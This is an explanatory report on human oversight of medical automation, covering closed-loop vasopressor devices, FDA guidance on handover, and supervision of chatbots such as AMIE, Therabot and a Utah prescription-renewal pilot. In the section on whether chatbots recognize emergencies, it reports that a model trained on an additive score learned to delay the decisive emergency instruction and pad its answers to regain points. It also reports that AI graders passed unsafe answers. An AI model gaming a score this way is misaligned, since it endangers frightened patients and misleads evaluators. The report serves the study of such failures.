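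A log of overrides can help a hospital find faults in its software, as the screeners' disagreements might have done in Pittsburgh. But if managers use the log to rank nurses, the nurses will override the software less often and the log will reveal fewer faults. The hospital should give the log to the people who maintain the software and keep it out of staff appraisals, except where someone has clearly been reckless.

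Mr Lund's night nurse was allowed to call the rapid response team himself, but he would have had to explain the call to the doctor if the patient turned out to be well. A hospital that wants nurses to make such calls has to treat unnecessary calls as a normal part of the work and tell both doctors and nurses that it does.

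## Devices that adjust treatment automatically

A closed-loop device adjusts treatment itself, which avoids the delay Mr Lund's night nurse faced in finding somebody who could treat him. The practitioner sets a target, such as a blood pressure, and then supervises. But a device that holds its target well can remove the sign that would normally show the patient is getting worse.

### From sensor to dose

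In a device that adjusts treatment automatically, a sensor measures a bodily variable, a control algorithm compares the measurement with a target and calculates a dose, and an actuator, such as an infusion pump, delivers it. The sensor then measures the patient's response, and the cycle repeats. Ventilators, anaesthesia machines, insulin pumps and systems that warm or cool the body can all work this way, according to *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), guidance for manufacturers from the FDA, the US drug and medical device regulator.

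A device that controls blood pressure with a vasopressor is a good example. The drug is usually noradrenaline, which American papers call norepinephrine. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, describe a simple controller that sets the infusion rate in millilitres an hour:

rate = 3 × (10 − error), kept between 0 and 60

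The error is the percentage by which the pressure is above the target, and is negative when the pressure is below it. When the pressure is on target, the patient gets 30 ml an hour. At 5% below target she gets 45 ml an hour, and at 10% below she gets the maximum of 60 ml.

This controller gives extra drug only while the pressure is low. If a patient came to need 45 ml an hour permanently, her pressure would settle 5% below the target, and somebody might notice. Systems for major surgery usually remove this lasting error with a proportional–integral–derivative (PID) controller, which adds three responses together:

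dose = *K*₁*e* + *K*₂∫*e* d*t* + *K*₃ d*e*/d*t*

Here *e* is the gap between the target and the measured pressure (target minus measured), and the three *K*s set the strength of each response. The first term responds to the present gap, the second to the gap accumulated over time, and the third to how fast the gap is changing. The second term keeps raising the dose until the gap has closed. This makes the control more precise but removes the slightly low reading that might have made a nurse look more closely.

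### How a steady pressure can hide a bleed

Suppose a woman is in intensive care after liver surgery, and a device is keeping her mean arterial pressure at 70 mmHg by adjusting her dose of noradrenaline. The device can give at most 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and each 0.10 raises her pressure by 10 mmHg. She starts to bleed internally at 20 ml a minute, and every 200 ml she loses lowers the pressure she would have without the drug by 5 mmHg. These numbers are invented.

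| Minutes | Blood lost (ml) | Pressure without drug | Dose | Displayed pressure | Pressure if the dose had stayed at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65 | 0.05 | 70 | 70 |
| 10 | 200 | 60 | 0.10 | 70 | 65 |
| 20 | 400 | 55 | 0.15 | 70 | 60 |
| 30 | 600 | 50 | 0.20 | 70 | 55 |
| 40 | 800 | 45 | 0.25 | 70 | 50 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 40 | 0.30 | 70 | 45 |
| 60 | 1,200 | 35 | 0.30 | 65 | 40 |
| 70 | 1,400 | 30 | 0.30 | 60 | 35 |

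The screen shows a blood pressure of 70 for 50 minutes, until the device reaches its maximum dose and the pressure starts to fall. If the monitor's alarm is set to sound below 65, it will go off just after 60 minutes, when the patient has lost 1.2 litres of blood. On a fixed dose, it would have gone off just after ten minutes, when she had lost 200 ml. The doctor who answers the later alarm takes over a much sicker patient, whose pressure would be about 35 without the drug.

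The device has worked as designed and done her some good, because an hour of very low blood pressure could have damaged her brain and kidneys. The danger is that nobody has started to look for a bleed. A real case would follow the table less closely. The patient's body would compensate for some of the early blood loss, and an attentive nurse might notice a fast pulse, a swollen abdomen or a drop in urine.

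Other measurements can also be falsely reassuring. *Does vasopressor therapy have an indication in hemorrhagic shock?* reviews animal experiments in which early vasopressors brought blood pressure, cardiac output (the amount of blood the heart pumps) and signs of how full the circulation was close to normal. In one experiment, animals subjected to both bleeding and a bacterial toxin received a vasopressor without fluid. Their filling pressures returned to normal, but they suffered widespread death of heart cells and severe kidney damage. In another, noradrenaline given with saline improved survival in bleeding rats, but the highest dose increased deaths. So a vasopressor can be reasonable treatment during a bleed if staff know how much the patient is getting and why.

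The FDA recognizes that a device can stabilize a patient so well that nobody notices them deteriorating. Without the device, an alarm or the need to change the dose would have alerted somebody. In an experiment described in *Physician-directed versus computerized closed-loop control* (2017), doctors who controlled blood pressure by hand changed the infusion between 12 and 80 times an hour. This is tedious, but a doctor who raises the dose for the tenth time will start to wonder why. The computer controlled pressure just as well as an anaesthetist who did nothing else, so it saves a lot of work. The display then has to show what doctors used to learn from adjusting the dose themselves, most simply by plotting the dose next to the pressure.

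An alarm on the dose would help more than an alarm on the pressure. If the device warned the nurse whenever the dose rose by 0.10 within half an hour, a warning would come at 20 minutes, when the woman had lost 400 ml and the device was still 30 minutes from its limit. Some warnings would be false, because anaesthetics and sedatives also lower blood pressure. If a second closed-loop device were controlling her sedation, one device could be compensating for the other. The FDA recommends that manufacturers study such interactions when people may use the devices together.

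Some systems control more than one treatment. *Automated hemodynamic resuscitation system for computer-controlled norepinephrine, vasopressin, and fluid therapy*, a study of eight dogs, describes a system that gives noradrenaline and fluid to restore both blood pressure and cardiac output. It automatically starts a second vasopressor once the noradrenaline dose exceeds 1 microgram per kilogram per minute. Giving fluid as well makes the system less likely to mask blood loss with noradrenaline alone. However, the readings on the display could stay steady while all three treatments are increasing. A doctor who had to order the second vasopressor would probably stop to ask why the patient needed it.

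### Faulty readings and slow responses

The example assumes that the device measures pressure correctly, but it may not. In these systems, an inflatable arm cuff gives a new reading about once a minute, and Felippe and colleagues put the total delay between a change in pressure and the drug's effect at two to four minutes. With a sensor inside an artery, that delay can be 10 to 30 seconds. A finger cuff measures continuously without a needle, but it becomes less reliable when blood vessels narrow, and vasopressors narrow them. In one study with an arm cuff, staff had to interrupt automatic control in 7 of 60 patients, mostly because shivering disturbed the readings.

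If readings stop, a device may keep using the last one. This is acceptable for a very short gap, but after several minutes the device is giving doses for a pressure the patient no longer has, much as Mr Lund's score of 6% described his condition two hours earlier.

More sophisticated software can make bad readings more dangerous. The designers of a system for caesarean births added a feature that gave the drug faster when blood pressure was dropping and more slowly when it was rising. The typical error increased from 9.5% to 13.1%. Felippe and colleagues think the new version was reacting to noise in the finger-cuff readings. They conclude that designers should match the complexity of the controller to the quality of the signal.

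After the pump reaches its maximum dose, the accumulated term in a PID controller can keep growing. If staff then gave the bleeding woman a transfusion and her pressure recovered, the device could be slow to reduce the dose and push her pressure too high. Engineers call this windup and can prevent it by limiting the accumulated term. A doctor who takes over when this happens needs to know about windup, or she may attribute the high pressure to the transfusion.

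### The FDA's closed-loop guidance

The FDA issued its nonbinding guidance in September 2023. It still listed the document as final in February 2026, apparently unchanged except for a note at the front about new quality-system rules. Al-Faruque (2023) reports in *FDA updates physiologic closed-loop control final guidance with industry feedback* that the final version kept most of the 2021 draft's advice on managing risk and added some hazards that manufacturers had asked the FDA to include, such as sensors whose calibration drifts over time.

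The FDA defines loss of situational awareness as a user's reduced awareness of the patient or the technology because a device makes and carries out clinical decisions automatically. It also warns of complacency and of skill degradation, a decline in the user's ability to decide and act when automation consistently does both. Because the FDA defines lost awareness and lost skill as effects of automation, a manufacturer can't easily blame them on careless users.

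Several recommendations cover the transfer of control between the device and staff. Entrance criteria are the information a device needs about the patient, the equipment and the surroundings before it starts an automatic mode. Exit criteria are the information it gives the user when that mode ends. If staff have treated the patient manually since then, the device should prompt them to enter what they gave before it restarts, because a safety limit on the total dose doesn't work if it omits manual doses. The screen should always show the current mode, and the device should tell users when and why it changes.

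A fallback mode is the state a device enters when it detects a fault and stops its automatic function. In the FDA's example, a sensor disconnects, and the device alerts the user and continues to give the drug at a predetermined rate. It also displays the reason for the change, the amount of drug already given, the patient's vital sign history and how to fix the problem. The fallback mode should not prevent users from taking over safely, and designers have to allow for the time users need to react.

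A fallback mode might never help the bleeding woman, because her device isn't faulty. For cases like hers, the FDA separately recommends a warning when a device approaches its safe limits or can't control the variable. Its example is a delivery rate that has been at the maximum for longer than expected, which in the table would happen some time after 50 minutes. The FDA also wants devices to display current and past doses, with alarms if necessary, so that staff don't discover a deterioration late. A manufacturer who followed that advice properly would warn staff much earlier.

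The recommended safety features include limits on the dose, the total amount given and how fast the dose can change. The last limit can help reveal a bleed. If the woman's device could raise the dose by only 0.03 every ten minutes, her pressure would fall below 65 just after 25 minutes instead of 60. But she would spend more time with slightly low pressure, and the device would respond too slowly to a sudden drop, so this setting would suit a stable patient better than one likely to become unstable.

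Some manufacturers rely on a warning in the instructions that the user must recognize a dangerous condition and intervene. The FDA wants them to provide test results showing that users can do this. Testers can connect the real device to a computer model of a patient, then simulate a bleed or disconnect a sensor. The FDA warns that some errors appear only in actual use, so manufacturers may also need to test devices in clinical settings and record how users respond when a fault occurs. A test of the woman's device should include a long period in which nothing goes wrong, because a participant who expects a fault every five minutes won't become complacent. The testers could also pause the test at 30 minutes and ask what dose she is receiving.

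The FDA suggests practice sessions in which people experience complacency, lost awareness, and failed automation or alarms. It expects this to encourage critical thinking, but cites no trial to support that. The doctors in Pakistan followed flawed AI advice even after a course on evaluating AI output, which is a reason for caution, although that course was different from practising with a failing device. Practice sessions probably need repeating, because a nurse may not see a real failure for months after training.

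The FDA's guidance gives no specific recommendations on designing machine-learning controllers, whose behaviour may be the hardest for a nurse to predict. The agency asks manufacturers who use machine learning to describe the model, its training and whether the data represent the intended patients, and to discuss their design and test plans with the agency. Most of the vasopressor systems that Felippe and colleagues reviewed still use fixed rules or PID control.

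### Handing the patient back

These recommendations can be arranged into a sequence for returning control to a person. For the bleeding woman, it might look like this:

| Step | What the device displays or does |
|---|---|
| Early warning | At 20 minutes: "Dose has tripled. Pressure steady at 70." |
| Reason | "More drug needed to hold pressure. Check for bleeding, infection or deeper sedation." |
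| Recent actions | A graph of pressure and dose over the past hour, with any drugs or fluids that staff gave by hand |
| Current dose | "0.15, half the maximum. Maximum in 30 minutes at this rate." |
| Safe holding state | Automatic control continues; if it has to stop, the pump holds the latest dose |
| Confirmation | The alert stays on until a named person enters the dose she wants; the screen then shows "MANUAL" |

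The device is still controlling pressure well when the early warning comes at 20 minutes, so the nurse doesn't need to take over yet. She can use the time to examine the patient, check the blood count and call the surgeon. If the first message came only when the device could no longer control the pressure, she would have to do all this while also working out how to dose the drug.

The holding state is the hardest step to design. If the pump stopped at 60 minutes, the woman's pressure would fall towards 35 as the drug wore off. If it held the dose at 0.30, her pressure would be 65 and would fall more slowly. Holding the dose is clearly safer for her, but it could harm a patient whose pressure is already rising. Holding a high rate might also be unsafe in an insulin pump that had lost its glucose sensor, because the patient's glucose could fall dangerously low without anyone knowing. Designers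 therefore have to choose the holding state for each drug and type of patient.

*Closed-Loop Control for Fluid Resuscitation* recommends alerting the clinician whenever a patient does not respond to fluid as expected, just as an autopilot alerts the pilot when he needs to take control. But unlike a pilot, who is already in the cockpit, an intensive-care nurse may be with another patient. If nobody confirms within a minute or two, the alert should go to a second person while the pump stays in its holding state.

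The FDA doesn't specify the confirmation step, although it does want manufacturers to check that users can respond to a fallback mode. Confirmation prevents a dangerous mistake, where the nurse silences the alarm and assumes the device has resumed control when she is now responsible for dosing. An "OK" button would not be enough, because people also press it to stop the noise. Entering a dose takes a few seconds longer but shows that somebody has made a decision.

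Some parts of a handover can't be built into the equipment. Felippe and colleagues recommend that hospitals decide in advance who watches the device, what should trigger a takeover and how staff record it. Mr Lund's hospital would also have to decide whether his nurse could change the dose without waiting for a doctor.

### What the trials measured

The trials mostly measured how well the device controlled its target. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) combined six randomized trials with 215 patients. Compared with manual adjustment, automatic control increased the share of time within the target range by 34 percentage points and reduced the share with low blood pressure by 18 points. These are large improvements, but there was no clear difference in complications, and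 no trial reported a significant difference in the length of intensive-care stays. The trials were too small to rule out a difference in either outcome. For major complications, the result was compatible with anything from an 85% reduction to more than a threefold increase.

Trials of automated anaesthesia have had more mixed results. In *Anesthesia Management via an Automated Control System for Propofol, Remifentanil, and Rocuronium*, a system that gave all three drugs kept sedation, pain relief and muscle relaxation adequate 87% of the time, compared with 65% under manual control. A trial in young children, *Clinical evaluation of bispectral index‐guided closed‐loop infusion of propofol for preschool children*, found a smaller advantage, with adequate depth of anaesthesia 80% of the time compared with 74%.

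A third trial, *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration*, automated only the painkiller during burn surgery. Patients were too deeply anaesthetized 51% of the time in the automatic group and 56% of the time in the other group. Automating one drug evidently doesn't ensure that somebody controls the rest well.

None of these figures shows how often a person stepped in. Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues did not include manual interventions among the outcomes they combined. Felippe and colleagues found that studies often describe, but do not measure, overrides, responses to alarms and the time needed to take over. Good results may therefore be partly due to an attentive doctor who corrected the device. One system for heart surgery controlled pressure better than manual treatment, but needed extensive preparation and continuous supervision.

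Time on target can also be misleading. In the invented bleed, the device kept the woman's pressure within 5 mmHg of the target for 60 of the 70 minutes, or 86% of the time, which would count as good control in a trial. To show what went wrong, researchers would have to record the dose, the time at the maximum and the time until somebody recognized the bleed.

A device that is active almost all the time also leaves staff little chance to practise. In *Systolic Arterial Pressure Control Using an Automated Closed-Loop System for Vasopressor Infusion*, a study of 12 surgical patients, the device gave noradrenaline for a median of 95% of the operation. Blood pressure was too low only 2% of the time. If hospitals used such devices for every major operation, new anaesthetists might rarely adjust the dose by hand.

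### What incident reports leave out

Rare failures may not appear in a trial of 30 patients, so regulators also collect incident reports. In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions involving their devices, while individual clinicians can report voluntarily. The FDA advises manufacturers to check these reports and recalls for any existing product they build into a closed-loop device. An occasional false reading from a blood-pressure monitor may be only a nuisance when a nurse can recognize it, but it may cause a controller to change the dose.

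In 2023, Lyell and colleagues published an analysis of 266 reports to the FDA about devices that use machine learning, covering 2015 to 2021. Most of the devices were not closed-loop, so the study mainly shows where problems arise around an algorithm. Problems with input data contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% of events involved a problem with how people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm as problems with the device itself. A year later, Handley and colleagues reviewed 429 reports on AI-enabled devices. They judged that AI might have contributed to the reported problem in about a quarter of them, and more than a third contained too little information to tell.

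These reports can alert a manufacturer to a hazard, but they can't show how common it is. Ten reports could come from a thousand uses or from a million, and a hospital that reports more incidents may just be more careful about reporting. The figure for harm is also unreliable, because people are probably more likely to report a mistake in using a device when it has hurt somebody. If a patient died after a bleed that a device had hidden, her doctors might reasonably attribute the death to the bleed and never report the device. People are also unlikely to file a report when a nurse notices a rising dose and prevents the harm.

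The device's log could fill some of these gaps. The FDA recommends that the log record dose adjustments, mode changes and interventions by clinicians. If a hospital's logs showed 12 takeovers in 3,000 hours of use, or four per 1,000 hours, staff could look up the dose and the patient's condition before each one. They could also check the cases in which the device stayed at its maximum and nobody intervened.

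## AI that talks with or monitors patients when no practitioner is present

If a patient tells a chatbot about something dangerous late at night, no practitioner will know unless the software passes it on. Practitioners also depend on the software to alert them when a patient uses a home monitor. By contrast, a closed-loop device usually has a nurse nearby, and a clinician using AI Consult sees the patient directly.

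### Six steps from software to a person

Suppose Mr Lund has recovered from his infection and gone home. Every evening a hospital chatbot asks him how he is, and can refer him to a nurse. One Friday he writes, "Fine, bit puffed on the stairs. My calf aches." He may have a blood clot in his leg, part of which has broken off and reached his lungs. This can kill him and needs treatment that night.

The software first has to detect the danger. Breathlessness and an aching calf each have harmless explanations, but soon after surgery the two together suggest a clot. A program that searches for alarming words would find none in the patient's message, which starts with "fine". If the chatbot asks only about his wound, he may never mention his leg.

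Once the AI identifies a possibly serious condition, it has to escalate the case to a practitioner. A model can list a clot among the possible causes of a patient's symptoms and still advise rest. A rule that escalates whenever the model is unsure could fail, because the model's confidence may not reflect its accuracy. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) found that its system's confidence rose during a conversation but was unrelated to whether its diagnoses were accurate. A fixed rule that escalates certain combinations of symptoms is cruder, but it works however confident the model is.

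The third step is to reach someone who is available. If the message goes to the surgical clinic's inbox, nobody may read it until Monday. The software needs the current rota and a second person to try if the first doesn't answer.

That person needs a usable summary, and one that said "mild fatigue and leg discomfort" would hide the problem. A hospital might have a second model check the summaries, but such checkers are weak at noticing what is missing. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which eight checker designs did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with one fact removed. They improved somewhat when they compared each fact in the transcript with the note. It is simpler to put Mr Lund's own words at the top of the summary, followed by the date of his operation, what the chatbot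 has told him and his phone number.

Next, somebody has to confirm that she has taken the case. A "delivered" mark shows only that a phone received the message. She should have to enter what she will do, as with the device handover, and the alert should go to someone else if she doesn't. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026) propose in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems* that every safety rule in such software have a defined trigger, response, owner and log entry. Nobody has tested their design, but an alert sent to a shared inbox clearly fails the requirement for an owner.

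Meanwhile the patient has to stay safe. An infusion pump can hold its last dose, but a chatbot can't do anything comparable for Mr Lund. It should tell him to call an ambulance, ask whether anyone is with him and escalate further if he doesn't reply. Telling him "A nurse will be in touch" could be worse than not replying, because he might stay at home waiting for the call.

If each of the six steps works 95% of the time, independently of the others, the whole handover works 0.95⁶ = 74% of the time. Perfect detection would raise that only to 77%, so if a hospital improves only its detection model, the handover would still fail in almost a quarter of urgent cases.

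### A doctor who watches every conversation

The most cautious pilot had a doctor present during every conversation between a patient and AMIE, Google's experimental chatbot for taking a medical history and suggesting diagnoses. Brodeur and colleagues ran the pilot between April and November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where 100 patients each typed to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro for the first 50 conversations, then switched to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become slow.

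A doctor watched the patient's screen through a video call, with her own camera and microphone off. She had instructions to stop the conversation for any of four reasons:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm himself or someone else
- significant distress related to the AI
- potential for clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

Afterwards she talked to the patient and corrected any errors.

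The doctors stopped none of the 100 conversations, but the true rate could still plausibly be 3 or 4 in 100, and for either Gemini model alone it could be about 7 in 100. The doctors stepped in with remarks three times. Two of the remarks dealt with emergencies, where an unsupervised chatbot would most need to be right. In one, a doctor asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, and in the other, a doctor clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. In the third, a doctor corrected AMIE about the date of an operation.

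The patients were also a fairly low-risk group. Clinic staff had judged that they didn't need emergency care, and the researchers excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental-health complaint. Even so, two of the 114 people who started had an excluded problem, because the reason on their booking wasn't what they wanted to discuss. A clinic therefore can't rely on booking reasons to keep high-risk patients away from a chatbot. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's handling of real emergencies hasn't been studied, and that patients may have behaved differently because they knew a doctor was watching.

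Passing the information to the treating clinician worked less well. Research staff emailed the transcript and a summary to the clinician before each visit. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 of those surveys they said they hadn't had a chance to review either document. This probably did little harm, since the patient was about to see them and could repeat everything, but an urgent warning sent the same way would often have gone unread.

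Clinicians who did read the documents found them helpful in 75% of cases, and some said in interviews that they now spent visits verifying information rather than gathering it. That may save time while reducing clinicians' awareness, as in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, but the Boston study didn't test this.

Putting a doctor on every call can't relieve a shortage of doctors. Alan Health, a telehealth platform, needs somewhat less of a doctor's time to supervise its chatbot, Mo. A doctor has to rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes and can edit the reply or take over the conversation. That delay is too long if a patient is about to hurt herself, though it is fine for a problem like a rash.

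### A doctor who approves the advice later

Google has also tested a version of AMIE that takes the patient's history by itself and leaves the advice to a doctor. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built it on Gemini 2.0 Flash and tried it on 60 invented cases with actors as patients. A second program screens each reply to keep out any diagnosis or treatment advice meant for that patient. After the conversation, the software drafts a medical note and a message to the patient. A primary care doctor, who was not present for the conversation, reads these next to the transcript, edits them, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

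The doctors approved the message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 cases. Independent physicians judged that the doctors hadn't edited it appropriately in 43% of cases. The doctors' edits didn't improve the quality of the diagnoses in 93% of cases and reduced it in 22%. So a doctor's approval added less protection than a patient might assume. The doctors had no special training for this, and they and the independent physicians may have wanted different things from a note. The doctors' edits did often add an escalation, such as a more urgent level of care, so the review sometimes had the right kind of effect.

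A reviewer also has no answers to questions the software didn't ask. The software covered 64% of the warning symptoms listed for each case, compared with 40% and 52% for two groups of clinicians working under the same restrictions. Even a good clinician wouldn't ask about all of them. In one case, the software overlooked pain in the upper right abdomen and therefore rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. The reviewing doctor could find that mistake because the transcript was on the same screen.

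In interviews, the doctors asked for more flexible ways to escalate a case or contact the patient directly. These options would matter even more in a real clinic, where a doctor might not see Mr Lund's message about his calf until hours after the conversation. The ban on individual advice, read strictly, would also prevent the software from telling him to go to hospital, so a real service would need an exception for emergencies.

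Reviewing a case took the doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study. That is the main reason to use this approach, which seems reasonable for problems that can wait until the next day.

### Staff who read messages after the patient has

Therabot is a chatbot from Dartmouth College for people with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. In its randomized trial, one group could use it as much as they liked for four weeks, while a control group of 104 people had no access. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that almost three-quarters of the Therabot group were receiving no medication or other therapy, so many of them had no therapist to notice if they got worse.

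In a trial of the therapy chatbot Therabot, staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, according to the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. Sources differ on whether staff read the chatbot's messages before or after they were sent. The Star's *This therapist helped clients feel better. It was AI* (2025) reports that a person reviewed every message before it was sent. The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that trained staff checked replies after they were sent and contacted participants to correct mistakes. The second account is more plausible, because staff who had read a bad reply in advance could have blocked it.

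Participants who used Therabot sent an average of 260 messages each. If there were about 100 of them, staff had some 26,000 exchanges to check and acted on 28, or one in roughly 900. Bainbridge warned about this kind of monitoring, in which people watch for rare problems. The 28 include only the problems that staff noticed. For a suicidal user, the important number is how many minutes passed before a person read the message, which a count of interventions doesn't measure.

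When a user mentioned suicide or self-harm, Therabot immediately told them that they needed a higher level of care and directed them to a national hotline. This is a sensible interim step, but the person in crisis still has to make the call and explain everything again to a stranger. A clinic could instead have the chatbot alert the clinic's own crisis worker, who reads the conversation and phones the user.

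### Review that relaxes as results come in

Utah is trying to move from full review to occasional checks. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for certain chronic conditions. It asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and whether the treatment is working. It isn't allowed to start a drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. State and federal law don't normally let software handle prescription renewals, but Utah waived the requirements (Associated Press, *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?*, 2026).

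The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) describes three phases of human review for prescription renewals by AI. In the first, a physician approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, a clinician reviews each renewal soon after the AI issues it. In the third, clinicians check a random sample. In every phase, the software must escalate cases that are complex, contain conflicting information or fall outside its guidelines, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician.

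Other accounts differ on how long full review lasts. Healthesystems, a pharmacy-benefits company, says the first phase covers 250 patients and the second the next 1,000. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, from the law firm Dinsmore, says full review covers the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which clinicians sample about 10%. The state's letter gives no number and says only that the system must first show consistent safety. If physicians review 250 renewals and find none dangerous, the true rate of dangerous renewals could still be above 1%. Reviewing 250 renewals per class gives that much assurance about each class, whereas 250 patients in total might include only a few who take a particular drug.

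The state published results from the first five months, which TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* summarizes as percentages. For every 1,000 requests, they work out like this:

| AI's decision | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | 655 | 65, wanted more information |
| Escalate (280) | 193 | 87, found it overcautious |

The 65 cases deserve the most attention because in the third phase those prescriptions would go straight to a pharmacy, and a 10% sample would include only six or seven of them. Most were probably harmless, since the physician may just have wanted a recent blood test. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the reported disagreements carried at most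 a "minor-to-moderate" risk. It also stated that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system.

The 91% agreement on renewals is less reassuring than it looks because physicians judged from the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new drug, the physician and the software would make the same mistake. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the state's AI office considered whether to require access to the patient's existing health record. The record would give reviewers a source besides the conversation, and having a separate source helped the screeners in Pittsburgh reject wrong scores.

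In April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That reason holds for the first phase but not for the third. Michelle Mello, a Stanford researcher quoted by TechTarget, warns that vendors may later change a tool substantially without the scrutiny it received at the start. Phase-one results describe the version that physicians reviewed, so the system should return to full review after a major change to the model, and also after a serious error. By October 2026, Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI, so its rules for relaxing review will affect more than prescription renewals. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) explains how those pilots work.

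The forms of supervision differ mainly in what a person can still prevent:

| Arrangement | When a person looks | What that person can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE in Boston | During the conversation | Further harm in the same conversation |
| AMIE with later approval | After the history, before the advice | Wrong advice, but not a dangerous delay |
| Therabot | After a message has gone out | Harm from a bad reply, if staff read it in time |
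| Utah, phase one | Before the prescription goes out | An unsuitable renewal |
| Utah, phase three | Later, for a sample | The same error in other patients |

A clinic should choose which one to use based on how fast harm can follow. Sampling may be enough for a blood-pressure tablet that a patient has taken for years, but someone talking about suicide needs a person within minutes.

### Whether chatbots recognize emergencies

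None of these pilots measured how often a chatbot recognizes an emergency or a suicidal crisis. The Boston clinic excluded such patients. Therabot's 15 safety interventions show that crises occur, but they don't show how many the software missed. Brodeur and colleagues cite recent research suggesting that chatbots with no human oversight and no link to a health service may advise less urgent care than patients need and respond unreliably to mental-health problems.

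A larger pilot of the same kind would be a slow way to find out. If one conversation in 200 involves an emergency, 100 conversations have a 61% chance of including none. Researchers can instead write test cases with known right answers and run them on a named version of a model. The cases should include emergencies described as casually as Mr Lund described his, and people who hint at suicide without using the word. The test also needs similar cases that are not emergencies, because otherwise a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital would pass.

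Scoring thousands of such conversations takes a lot of clinicians' time, so developers often have another model do it. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe how this can go wrong. In an evaluation of software for children's care, AI graders passed between 89% and 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. In another study, researchers trained a model on a score that added up points for many separate items. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and to make up for the lost points by adding extra advice. A frightened patient may stop reading before reaching that instruction. Clinicians should therefore grade the emergency cases themselves and record whether the instruction comes first.

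### Earlier alerts with nobody to answer them

Home monitors have the same problem as chatbots, except that the patient may not have complained of anything. When a watch or scale detects a change, somebody has to decide what it means and reach the patient. The opinion article *Real-World Data Needs Real-World Doctors* (Price and Von Raesfeld, 2026) argues that detection now takes minutes while a clinical response can take weeks. A patient who gets an alert but no appointment only worries for longer. The article has no trial data, but simple arithmetic supports its concern.

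Suppose home monitors detect worsening heart failure two days before patients would notice it. The monitors send 44 alerts a day, and the nurses at the monitoring centre can assess 40, in order of arrival, so the backlog grows by four alerts a day. After 20 days it reaches 80 alerts, or two days' work, and the nurses assess a new alert no sooner than the patient would notice the problem. After 30 days the wait is three days, and a patient who feels breathless but doesn't phone, because he assumes someone is watching his readings, is worse off than he would be without a monitor.

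Sorting alerts by urgency would protect the sickest patients if the sorting is right, but the others would wait even longer. The lasting remedies are to hire another nurse, enrol fewer patients or raise the alert threshold. Price and Von Raesfeld suggest that patients and clinicians decide together which alerts come first and how quickly someone should respond. A hospital should also tell patients what happens to alerts at night. If patients know that nobody reads them between six in the evening and eight in the morning, they can call an ambulance instead of waiting.

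### When a missing reading counts as a warning

Monitoring software can also fail without raising an alert, because a patient who stops measuring his blood pressure produces no abnormal readings for it to report. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats missing readings as a danger. A language model, Qwen3-8B, drafts a report on how well a patient with a chronic disease is following the treatment plan, and labels the case "urgent", "attention" or "stable". If the patient has missed a critical monitoring task, such as daily blood-pressure checks in hypertension or glucose checks in diabetes, a fixed rule overrides the model and labels the case urgent, whatever the other data show.

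The rule is sound in principle because it doesn't depend on the model detecting anything. How well it works in practice depends on how many missed checks trigger it, which Zhang and colleagues don't specify. Suppose a clinic has 200 patients with hypertension, and each forgets the check on 10% of days, at random. If one missed check in a week is enough, the rule will label about 104 patients urgent every week, and the label will soon be useless. If it takes two missed days in a row, the rule will label about 11. The clinic could have the software send a reminder after the first missed day and alert a nurse after the second.

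Three physicians tried the system on 24 cases, 14 of them urgent. They rated its urgency labels at 5.04 out of 10, where 5 meant as good as their own usual practice. They changed only about 8% of the draft text, but reviewing a report took them about as long as writing one. Zhang and colleagues think this is because physicians feel obliged to check all of a report they are liable for. This checking is encouraging for safety, as long as physicians don't become complacent.

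The "urgent" label also only adds a red badge in the physician's queue, and physicians can still review cases in any order. If nobody opens the queue over a weekend, the rule flags the problem as urgent but nobody sees it. The clinic would still have to send urgent cases to a nurse on duty, who phones the patient and records what she finds.

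## What laws and official guidance require of human oversight

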